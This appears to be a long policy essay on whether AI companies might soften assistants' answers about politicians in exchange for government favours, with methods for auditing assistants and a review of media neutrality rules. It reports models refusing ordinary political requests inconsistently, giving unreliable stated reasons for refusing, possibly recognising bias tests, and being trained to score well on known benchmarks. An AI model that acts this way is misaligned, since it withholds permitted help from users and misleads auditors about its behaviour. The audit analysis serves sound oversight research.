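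A trade would still be possible after the midterms, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and his departments still decide on export licences, defence contracts and mergers. Congress can expose such favours but can't grant most of them. Companies also have a new majority to placate. A committee chair who dislikes what an assistant tells people about Democrats can threaten a hearing, much as Missouri's attorney general threatened a consumer-protection case. A cautious company might respond by making its assistant blander about both parties, which would help whichever side had more to hide.

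### Reasons to take the risk seriously

The main concern is that neither side may have to give up much in the trade. Users may be slow to suspect a slant if they chose the assistant because it was free or came with their phone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many users will not know a model's partisan reputation, or will pick the cheapest model regardless. Rich people could then finance models as political investments, as they already do with newspapers.

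Finke and Casper's results make this more plausible. Companies that promise fairness in public have released models that go easier on their own makers, and few users could have known. If that kind of bias can get through a company's checks, one that favours an important minister might too. But a company has a stronger reason to protect its own name than a politician's. The newest models from the four companies with a bias were also the least partial, although they may have detected the test.

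Governments can also learn from one another. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes how methods developed in countries such as Hungary, Turkey and Russia have spread abroad, and identifies a "tech-oligarchic" model taking shape in the United States. A government that already controls its newspapers and broadcasters would gain much more from silencing assistants than the calculation above suggests, because assistants might be among the last places where people could still learn about the auditor's report. Silencing them would then be worth close to the full 1,000, and the price would still be low.

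This argument is strongest for countries where the press is already weak. Where the press is free, people can learn most of what an assistant leaves out from other sources, and the small effects of covert slant found so far would rarely justify the risk of a scandal. The argument also assumes that there will still be only a few companies. If assistants become cheap to build, a government may need to deal with dozens, though Trombetta and Rossignoli's result is a reason not to rely on the number of companies alone.

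### Reasons to think it overstated

Nobody has shown that an AI company has made this trade. The political tilts that researchers have found in models' answers mostly have other explanations. When Waight and her colleagues found that state media make those answers more favourable to some governments, their co-author Margaret Roberts said this was "not evidence that AI companies set out to curry favor", according to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*. In many countries, an owner who wants a minister's goodwill can make a donation instead.

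Assistants may be worth less to a minister than their audience suggests. In explaining why Montesinos paid so much for television, McMillan and Zoido point out that citizens who learn of a scandal will protest only if others are likely to join in. Television viewers know that everyone else has heard the news too, but an assistant answers each person separately. A million people could learn about the rail contract from ChatGPT without any of them knowing that the others had, so its honest answers threaten a minister less than a news bulletin would. For the same reason, people who replaced the evening news with assistants would find it harder to act together, even if every answer were fair.

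The lack of known cases is weak evidence against such bargains, because if one succeeded, outsiders could find only a small change in answers that few people had saved. Montesinos's deals lasted two years even though the country had some brave newspapers. The complaints from Missouri and India suggest that officials value an assistant's answers more than the votes at stake would justify.

Competition is a better reason to doubt that the bargain would hold. An AI company gains little by being the only one to report a minister's failings, but it might win many of a rival's customers by showing that the rival had hidden them, and it has the staff and computing power to test for this. Competition offers less protection when all the companies depend on the same officials for chips, contracts and data-centre permits, because a company that exposed its rival's arrangement would also embarrass the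 minister who decides its own applications.

The companies don't need to conspire, either. Platformer notes that Meta stopped fact-checking political speech after politicians complained, without any known promise in return. If each AI company separately decides that frank answers about powerful people bring more trouble than they are worth, all their assistants will become evasive at about the same time. The government then gets much of the silence it would have to buy in Besley and Prat's model, without paying any of the owners.

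## Auditing assistants for political favours

An AI company may have reasons not to expose a rival that has softened its answers, but outsiders can question the rival's assistant as often as they like. An audit is a systematic test of this kind, run by the maker or an outsider. Companies, journalists and academics published several political audits in 2025 and 2026. Most looked for a lean to the left or right, which a favour to one minister may not involve.

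### Questions from the left and the right

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. The angriest conservative question on immigration, for example, includes the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most biased. The scores were based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

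The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry questions produced the most bias, and angry liberal questions produced more than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed any sign of political bias.

The 0.01% figure offers limited reassurance because few people talk to chatbots about politics. If ChatGPT users discuss elections about as rarely as American Claude users do, in roughly 0.5% of conversations, then 0.01% of all answers could be up to 2% of the answers about elections. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, and a company could easily use search to hide the auditor's report.

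Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) pairs requests from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence across 1,350 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. It tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect such scores.

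*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler differences by asking models to praise and to attack matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. One measure records whether the tone and framing match, and the other whether the model gives a substantive answer. A model that hedges about everything scores well on tone and badly on substance, while a model that eagerly argues whatever the user wants does the reverse.

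GPT-5.5 scored 38% for matching tone and 76% for substance. In one example it wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the commercial models, with 47% and 88%, but the later Grok 4.3 scored only 25% and 72%. These scores are much lower than those on Anthropic's test, mainly because this test penalises small rhetorical differences that Anthropic's ignores. Phan and colleagues argue that each difference may be defensible and that the bias shows only when someone adds them up. Detecting bias in the June answer from the invented case, in which every statement was true, would also require adding up such differences.

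### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5, the model behind the main free version of ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that changed the test conditions one at a time. The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title.

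| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party's supporters favoured their side's answer. That threshold is reasonable, but a different one would have given different numbers. When the replication scored overall leaning as well as whether answers included both sides' arguments, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers were still at least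 slightly left of centre.

The Post therefore seems to have found a real but moderate lean and greatly exaggerated it. The word limit alone accounted for about 18 points, which is a larger shift than a company might need to please a minister. For an auditor looking for a favour, asking an assistant the same questions in the same words on two dates is therefore safer than relying on how biased it looks on one day, because the quirks of the wording affect both results.

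### Comparing governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is more useful for detecting favours because it compares how models treat different governments. In March 2026 the Board gave ten models the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeating each request five times. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

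When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the places that punish criticism and 14% of requests about the others. Refusal rates varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16% respectively, while Grok 4 Fast refused none.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, a democracy with strong protection for free speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other four free countries. An auditor who looked only at the 16% average for free countries would have missed this difference. The Board does not know what caused it.

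The stated reasons for refusing were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make four of five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, once citing a rule that it said applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The Board also asked models whether leaders were doing a good job, whether users should support them and whether there were good reasons to protest. The result that most resembles a favour came from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 took the Chinese authorities' side in all 60 of its clear answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. DeepSeek-R1 took the Turkish authorities' side only 2% of the time. A company that had traded favourable answers to one government might show the same pattern, but China's rules for AI services are enough to explain DeepSeek's.

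Some of the models' apparent sympathy for repressive governments may also be concern for users. Models more often advised against protesting in places that punish criticism, and their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the free countries. The Board tested in English, from an Australian address, through cloud services for developers, with the services' extra safety filters switched off. Its results therefore describe the models more than the apps most people use.

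### Changing who asks

Timoneda varied the user's political identity, rather than the government, in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The user revealed this identity over seven messages, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 10. Timoneda also counted refusals as results, including replies that presented both sides without choosing one.

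GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone's questions about abortion and shifted its answers towards each user's view. Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, refused all 900 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of its answers to every other group. All six systems readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so any restraint on abortion can't come from an inability to adapt.

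The same experiment found a change between two versions of Grok. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, kept the transcripts, and ran the script on Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale where 10 means that abortion should always be legal, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer moved towards liberal users, giving them answers that averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but its answers to strong conservatives still averaged 0.8. If refusals count as 5, the overall averages are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

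A test that reported only the average would have shown a small move to the right and missed that answers to strongly liberal users scored about five points lower. Few of Grok 3's replies took a position, and only one model scored this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. The change also fits Elon Musk's stated wishes for Grok, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

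### What an average hides

Assistants that behave quite differently can also have the same average score. Timoneda points out that an assistant that refuses every question, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that tells each side what it wants to hear could all average 5.

An average score also dilutes bias that concerns one person. If a company's answers on one of OpenAI's 100 topics went from 0 to 1, the most biased score possible, the overall score would rise by 0.01, about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Bias about one minister's rail contract would raise it even less, because the contract is far narrower than a topic such as immigration.

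The contract isn't a left-right issue either. A cost overrun embarrasses a socialist minister as much as a conservative one, and an auditor's report has no opposite for a tester to pair it with. A company that wants favours from whoever is in office might help a left-wing government in one country and a right-wing government in another, and the two biases would cancel out on a left-right scale.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. It found that, apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington's politics. This is some evidence against a general move to please the Trump administration, but such quizzes could miss narrower favours. A chatbot could give the same answers about taxes and abortion as before while leaving out one official's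 failures.

### A test built around a decision

Szeidl and Szucs learned most about Hungary's newspapers by comparing advertising before and after a known event, such as the sale of a paper. An auditor can similarly compare an assistant's answers before and after regulatory decisions, since the dates of merger reviews and public tenders are often published. The auditor identifies the officials who will decide, writes a fixed list of questions about them and asks the assistant these questions every week, saving each answer and the sources it links to. These records have to begin before anyone suspects a trade, so in practice they would need to cover all senior ministers.

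In the invented case, the list might include questions about what the economy minister has achieved, what critics have said and whether the rail contract stayed within budget. The last question doesn't name the minister because many users would ask about the contract without mentioning him or her. The auditor then asks the same kinds of question about the minister's predecessor, the opposition's candidate for the job and economy ministers abroad, using each comparison to test an innocent explanation for favourable answers about the minister.

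| What the auditor compares with the answers about the minister | Innocent explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same assistant's answers about the predecessor and the opposition | The company made the assistant blander about all politicians |
| The same assistant's answers about foreign ministers | The company restricted political answers in this country |
| Rival assistants' answers about the minister | The news about the minister changed |
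| The same assistant's earlier answers | The answers were already drifting before the merger |

Before the first run, the auditor lists the documented criticisms of the minister, including those made by the national auditor. An answer counts as critical if it mentions at least one of them. This method relies less on a judge's opinion than scoring tone would, and a company can check the result by reading the saved answers.

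Auditors should count refusals separately, because excluding them can hide a change. Suppose that in March 60 out of 100 answers mention the criticism. In June the assistant refuses 30 times, mentions the criticism 42 times and leaves it out 28 times. An auditor who excludes the refusals gets 42 out of 70, which is still 60%, and reports no change. But the assistant now mentions the criticism in response to only 42% of all the questions, down from 60%.

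The auditor also has to test the app that the public uses. Most of the audits above used the interface that companies sell to developers, because a program can send thousands of questions through it. OpenAI's objection to Convovo's election study, which used the same kind of interface, was therefore fair, but it applies equally to tests that find no favour. An owner in a hurry would change the system prompt, the search or the filters, which are part of the app, so a test of the model alone could miss the favour entirely.

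Testing both the app and the bare model helps to locate a change. If the app's answers about the minister soften while the bare model's stay the same, the company has probably changed something it built around the model. If both soften, the model itself may have changed. The app is slower to test and may need real accounts and human volunteers.

For the search step, the auditor can count which sources the answers cite, as two audits from 2026 did. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and researchers from NewsGuard, which rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They collected the chatbots' answers and citations, and according to NPR's headline, the chatbots did surprisingly well. Forum AI got much worse results when it put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude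 and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Their election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because ordinary mistakes are so common, one missing fact in one answer is almost no evidence of a political favour.

### Counting the answers

Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 of the assistant's answers about the minister in March and another 1,000 in June, and does the same for a group of rival assistants.

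| Share of answers that mention a criticism | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's assistant | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Rival assistants | 58% | 56% | −2 points |

The two-point fall among the rivals is an estimate of the effect of changes in the news. Perhaps newspapers had stopped writing about the rail contract. The company's assistant fell by 12 points, 10 more than the rivals. With 1,000 answers in each cell, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true excess drop probably lies between 4 and 16 points.

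If the share of critical answers about the minister's predecessor also fell by 11 points in the company's assistant but stayed level in other companies' assistants, the company probably made its assistant milder about everyone. That might still suit the minister, but it looks more like caution than a favour.

Smaller changes need many more answers. Let p be the average of the two shares, d the fall that the auditor wants to be able to detect, and n the number of answers needed from each release of the assistant. A common approximation is

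n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d²

The figure 15.7 is for a test that raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed and detects a real fall of size d four times in five. For a fall from 60% to 50%, p is 0.55 and d is 0.1, so the auditor needs roughly 390 answers from each release. Halving d roughly quadruples that number, so a fall to 55% takes roughly 1,500 answers. A fall to 58% takes about 9,500.

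These numbers cover one assistant on two dates. Measuring the excess over rivals adds the rivals' random variation, so if the auditor collects equally many answers from them, each group must be about twice as large. The formula also assumes that every answer is independent. Asking one question 390 times gives a good estimate for that question but little information about others that a voter might ask.

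Rival assistants can also change for unrelated reasons. If the changes among five rivals ranged from a nine-point fall to a five-point rise, an excess drop of 10 points would be much less striking than if all five had moved by one or two points. An auditor should therefore publish each rival's change as well as their average.

The comparison fails completely if the rivals, who may depend on the same minister, soften their answers too, because the excess drop would then be near zero. The auditor can address this by also testing a model that it has downloaded and keeps unchanged. Each week, it gives this model the same news articles and questions as the commercial assistants. The model's maker can't alter that copy, so apart from chance, only the articles can change its answers. If it gives as many critical answers as before while all the commercial assistants give fewer, the news is unlikely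 to be the cause.

A company could also spread the change over a year, or make it well before announcing the purchase. Weekly records would show a slow slide, but no sudden drop to tie to the merger.

### Users, known tests and judges

In Timoneda's experiment, Grok 4.3 rated the case for human-caused climate change 9.6 out of 10 when the user had revealed nothing, and 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. The auditor would therefore need to repeat the test with different kinds of user. Even five identities, at 390 answers each, would require 1,950 answers per release. Having volunteers ask from their own accounts, as in the Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory, is more realistic but gives the auditor fewer answers and less control.

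A company may also recognise the test, since a voter is unlikely to ask about the same minister 390 times from one account. Spreading the questions among many accounts and mixing them with ordinary requests would make the test harder to recognise.

More subtly, a company could train its assistant to score well on published tests. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model on roughly 1,000 prompts, and it then beat every commercial model they tested, scoring 61.5% for tone and 95.1% for substance. They were trying to reduce bias, and the model also improved on tests it had not trained on, so it had learned more than how to pass one test. But their result shows how little training a company would need to raise its score on a known measure. An assistant could treat Obama and Reagan identically and still leave out the rail contract.

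The auditor can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. Secret questions are hard for others to check, so the auditor should publish each set, with the answers, after retiring it. The core questions about the minister have to stay the same, or the March and June results won't be comparable.

A model used as a judge brings its own bias, especially when it comes from the company being tested. Anthropic checked its results with other graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they learned from similar text and miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite,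 neutral reply that hadn't done what the user asked. A judge that accepts such replies would miss an evasive answer about a minister.

Timoneda's two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the six systems in the experiment. They classified 93.9% of answers the same way, and the main results held with either judge alone. They agreed less closely with a human coder on 700 answers, with 78% of scores within one point. Agreement with humans is higher on simpler questions. The Oversight Board trained classifiers only to recognise refusals, and they agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. Checking whether an answer mentions the auditor's criticism is similarly simple.

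Companies update their models, so the auditor should also score the March and June answers with the same version of the judge. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from a change in the judge rather than in the assistant.

Human judges have political views of their own, so agreement across party lines is useful evidence about the tone of answers. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in the answers of popular models. Such agreement wouldn't reveal an omission, because readers rate only the text they are shown.

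### News, false alarms and motives

One assistant can lose access to news that its rivals still have. The newspaper that broke the rail-contract story might end its licensing deal with the company or block its search program. The assistant would then stop citing the story while its rivals continued, which would produce an excess drop without any favour. An auditor can check the saved sources to see whether the assistant lost that newspaper's articles on every subject or only on the minister.

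An audit can also produce false alarms by chance. Suppose an auditor follows 200 regulatory decisions, and companies have traded answers for two of them. At the usual threshold, about five of the other 198 would show a significant softening by luck. The test would detect one or two of the real trades if the change in answers was large enough, so most of the alarms would be false. Publishing the questions' scoring rules and the dates in advance would stop the auditor from picking the most suspicious of many comparisons afterwards, but it wouldn't remove these false alarms. Repeating the test with fresh answers would remove most of them.

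A drop that remains after these checks still doesn't prove a bargain, because caution or the owner's own politics could also have caused it. The judges in the Netanyahu trial doubted the bribery charge even though prosecutors had a list of requests for coverage and a witness from inside the government, neither of which an audit would have.

An audit can narrow the search, though. The saved answers might show that the criticism disappeared in the second week of May, from the app but not from the bare model, and only in answers about this minister. An investigator with access to the company's records would then know to check that week's changes to the system prompt, search settings and filters, and to ask who requested them.

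## Neutrality rules and their limits

Even if an investigator found out who had requested the changes, the company might have broken no law unless a prosecutor could prove a bribe. A neutrality rule, which is a legal or contractual duty to treat political sides evenly, would make the softened June answer itself a violation, whatever the company's reasons. But the rule has to define an even-handed answer, and somebody has to judge whether answers meet that definition.

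### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose a user asks whether the economy minister has managed public contracts well. A rail contract ran 40% over budget, and the national auditor blamed the ministry. The minister's predecessor, from the other main party, built a port that cost 2% more than planned. An assistant could give several different answers and call each of them neutral.

| What neutrality means | The assistant's answer about the minister | What goes wrong |
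|---|---|---|
| Refusing | It does not assess politicians' records. | The user never hears of the auditor's report. |
| Presenting both sides | The ministry blames steel prices, and its critics blame poor planning. | An official finding looks like one party's opinion. |
| Treating mirrored requests alike | It praises and criticises the minister as much as it would the predecessor. | The minister looks better than the facts allow, or the predecessor looks worse. |
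| Following the evidence | The contract ran 40% over budget, and the auditor held the ministry responsible. | The company decides which evidence counts. |

A company that wanted to please the minister would choose refusal, and could defend it as the most cautious kind of neutrality. Most paired-prompt tests measure mirrored treatment. In a better version of mirrored treatment than the one in the table, the assistant could apply the same standard to both politicians, checking what each project cost and what the auditor found, and then report that one did much worse. A tester who compared only the tone of the two answers would score that as bias.

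### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer to a political question can be completely neutral. Moderate opinions are political too, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check an answer for neutrality, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Models also learn from biased text and biased raters. Because their output is partly random, even a model that was neutral on average would slant some of its answers.

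Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to get closer to it. An assistant can refuse, answer a related but safer question, set out every reasonable view, or label its answer as slanted. Across all of an assistant's answers, a company can treat users and topics uniformly, adapt to each user's politics, or publish the assistant's known biases. The eighth way is to have many assistants with different slants for people to choose among. The list does not include following the evidence, although Fisher and colleagues expect plain answers about how to vote and about basic human rights.

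Every method of staying neutral has a drawback. If a user asks what share of the budget schools should get, and the assistant says only that they now get 30%, the user may conclude that 30% is right. Presenting all views can make a weak argument seem as good as a strong one.

Their own test suggests that such habits can spread to questions about human rights. They asked several models from early 2025 opinion questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. On contested political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 21% of its answers. GPT-4o classified all the answers, and human checkers agreed with only 75% of its labels in a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

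Although perfect neutrality is impossible, an enforcer can still look for a favour by comparing the June answer with the March answer, or answers about the minister with answers about the predecessor. Neither comparison requires knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would be. Hidden intentions are a bigger obstacle, because under a rule that forbids only deliberate slant, the enforcer must go back to looking for messages between the company and the minister.

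### The Fairness Doctrine

American broadcasters worked under a neutrality rule, the FCC's Fairness Doctrine, for almost forty years. From 1949 it required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. Stations did not have to balance each programme or give every side equal time, and they chose the speakers themselves. The FCC acted mainly on complaints and usually just told a station to offer time to the other side. But in 1970 it refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania station run by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire, partly for breaking the doctrine.

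The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that because radio frequencies were scarce, the government could require stations to give airtime to people who disagreed with them. But in 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers, because editors decide what to print.

In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*, a 1975 book that covers the history of *Red Lion*, the journalist Fred Friendly reported that Democrats had organised fairness complaints against hostile right-wing stations in the 1960s. Bill Ruder, who had worked in President Kennedy's commerce department, told Friendly they had hoped the expense of answering complaints would persuade the stations to drop political programmes. The party in power had the most to gain from using the rule, even though the rule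 was even-handed.

A station could also avoid trouble by covering less politics, even though the fairness doctrine required coverage. In 1985 the FCC concluded that stations were doing this, relying partly on accounts from broadcasters who wanted the rule abolished. President Reagan vetoed a bill to write the doctrine into law in June 1987, and the FCC stopped enforcing it that August. Opinionated talk radio, most of it conservative, then spread quickly. An AI company under a similar rule would find it even easier to avoid politics, since refusing to answer takes almost no effort and leaves no airtime to fill.

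### Due impartiality in Britain

Britain's Communications Act 2003 still requires due impartiality in television and radio news, and in other programmes about political controversy or current public policy. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rule. Ofcom's *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions* explains that an impartial broadcaster takes no side, and that the word "due" lets the standard vary with the subject and type of programme, so broadcasters need not give every opinion equal time. Ofcom must also take account of the right to free expression (Baxter, 2023). The rule does not cover newspapers or AI assistants.

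In February 2024, a few months before an election, GB News broadcast an hour in which the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. It had no equivalent programme confirmed for any other party leader, though it said it had been in talks with Keir Starmer's office. According to Stanley (2026), in *A fine old mess*, Ofcom received over 500 complaints and found that GB News had broken the code. Ofcom put off deciding the penalty until after the election, then fined the channel £100,000 in October 2024. GB News challenged the fine in court, but the High Court upheld it on 4 December 2026. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the channel is considering an appeal.

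By then Sunak had been out of office for more than two years. A regulator this slow would not stop a company from softening its answers in June to win an approval in July, although the prospect of a fine might deter the company.

The courts can also overturn Ofcom's rulings. Ofcom had ruled against GB News for letting Conservative MPs read out news while presenting current affairs programmes, but a High Court judge quashed two of those decisions. Tobitt reports in the trade publication Press Gazette that Ofcom then withdrew three more and dropped five other investigations.

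Ofcom judges programmes independently of the government, and fees from the companies it regulates pay for most of its work. But a minister appoints its chair and other non-executive directors. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the Daily Mail, as chair. The interview panel judged him unsuitable, ministers restarted the competition, and he withdrew. The job went to Michael Grade, a Conservative peer.

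Critics accuse Ofcom of being too lenient. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham's government is "exploring what action to take" about MPs, such as Nigel Farage, who present programmes on GB News. There is a good case for stopping politicians from interviewing their own side, but such a rule would also take an opponent of the government off the air.

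In October 2026 an MP asked Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, whether Ofcom was too soft on GB News. He replied that two prominent critics, Stewart Purvis and Alan Rusbridger, should set up a left-wing equivalent. Barnett (2026), who advises Parliament on broadcasting, argues in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* that Ofcom misunderstands the law. Cheshire was describing what Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity, in which biased outlets balance one another, whereas the Communications Act requires each broadcaster to be impartial. Since a regulator and an expert can disagree about this after two decades of enforcement, a new rule for AI assistants would need to be clear from the start about which kind of neutrality it requires.

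Ofcom also relies heavily on viewers, and hundreds of them could complain about the same programme. Users of an assistant each see a different answer in private, so a regulator would have to run its own tests. (EU law reaches political slant in assistants mostly as a by-product of rules on other harms, according to Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*.)

### The American order on "woke AI"

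*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily learn of them.

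Because of that exception, a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so in principle the order allows a partisan model if its maker is open about it. But DEI is the only dogma the order names, and all its examples of biased AI offended conservatives, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. In a commentary on Trump's AI orders, Brookings asks what a ban on such dogmas means in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination.

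The order applies to federal purchases, not to the assistants the public uses. Trump wrote in it that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But at the signing he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Outsiders can't enforce the order. America.gov has refused to say who won the 2020 election, which is hard to reconcile with the order's requirement of truthful answers to factual questions, but the order gives users no right to sue over such refusals.

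*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), the White House budget office's December 2025 guidance, explains how agencies should apply the order. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, the model's standard documentation, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of answers that filters block, and bias test results. National security systems are exempt, though the office encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

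Agencies can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with the regulations of any other government. The answer might reveal a political slant added to satisfy Beijing. The guidance does not suggest asking about changes made to please an American official, the question most relevant to an exchange of favours in the United States.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, then turned the principles into a standard contract clause. It published two drafts before settling the text.

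| Version | What the contractor must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make commercial efforts to ensure that the AI is truthful and does not favour "dogmas" such as DEI | Test with its own benchmarks, which it need not disclose; suspend use until the contractor fixes the problem; charge removal costs |
| June 2026 draft | Much the same, without naming DEI | End the contract for bias only after written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem; charge limited removal costs |
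| Final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content"; suspend use at any time; charge removal costs of up to 25% of the order |

The first row comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the second from the law firm Crowell's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the third from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

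The changes followed complaints from industry. Many contractors resell or host models that other companies trained, and a trade coalition told the GSA that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a formal rulemaking must still follow.

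The GSA therefore dropped most of the neutrality duty within months of trying to write it into a contract. It kept a duty of accuracy, which is easier to test. It also kept its powers to test models and stop using them, which no longer depend on a detailed definition of neutrality.

### Who decides what is neutral

Whoever defines neutrality gains a way to demand favours. If the economy minister's department also judged whether assistants were neutral, an official could call the March answer, with its paragraph on the auditor's criticism, "unsolicited ideological content". The company would then remove the criticism and describe the change as compliance. The two sides would no longer need a secret bargain, because they could cite the rule as a respectable reason for the June answer.

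Vague terms make this easier. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, but thinks the final clause is less open to political abuse than the drafts were. Nobody has reported an agency using the clause to punish a company over an assistant's answers, but the clause is only weeks old.

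American politicians have already made opposite complaints in the name of fairness. In March 2025 the Republican congressman Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Platformer notes that Missouri, in its letters four months later, was in effect objecting that the companies were not censoring enough.

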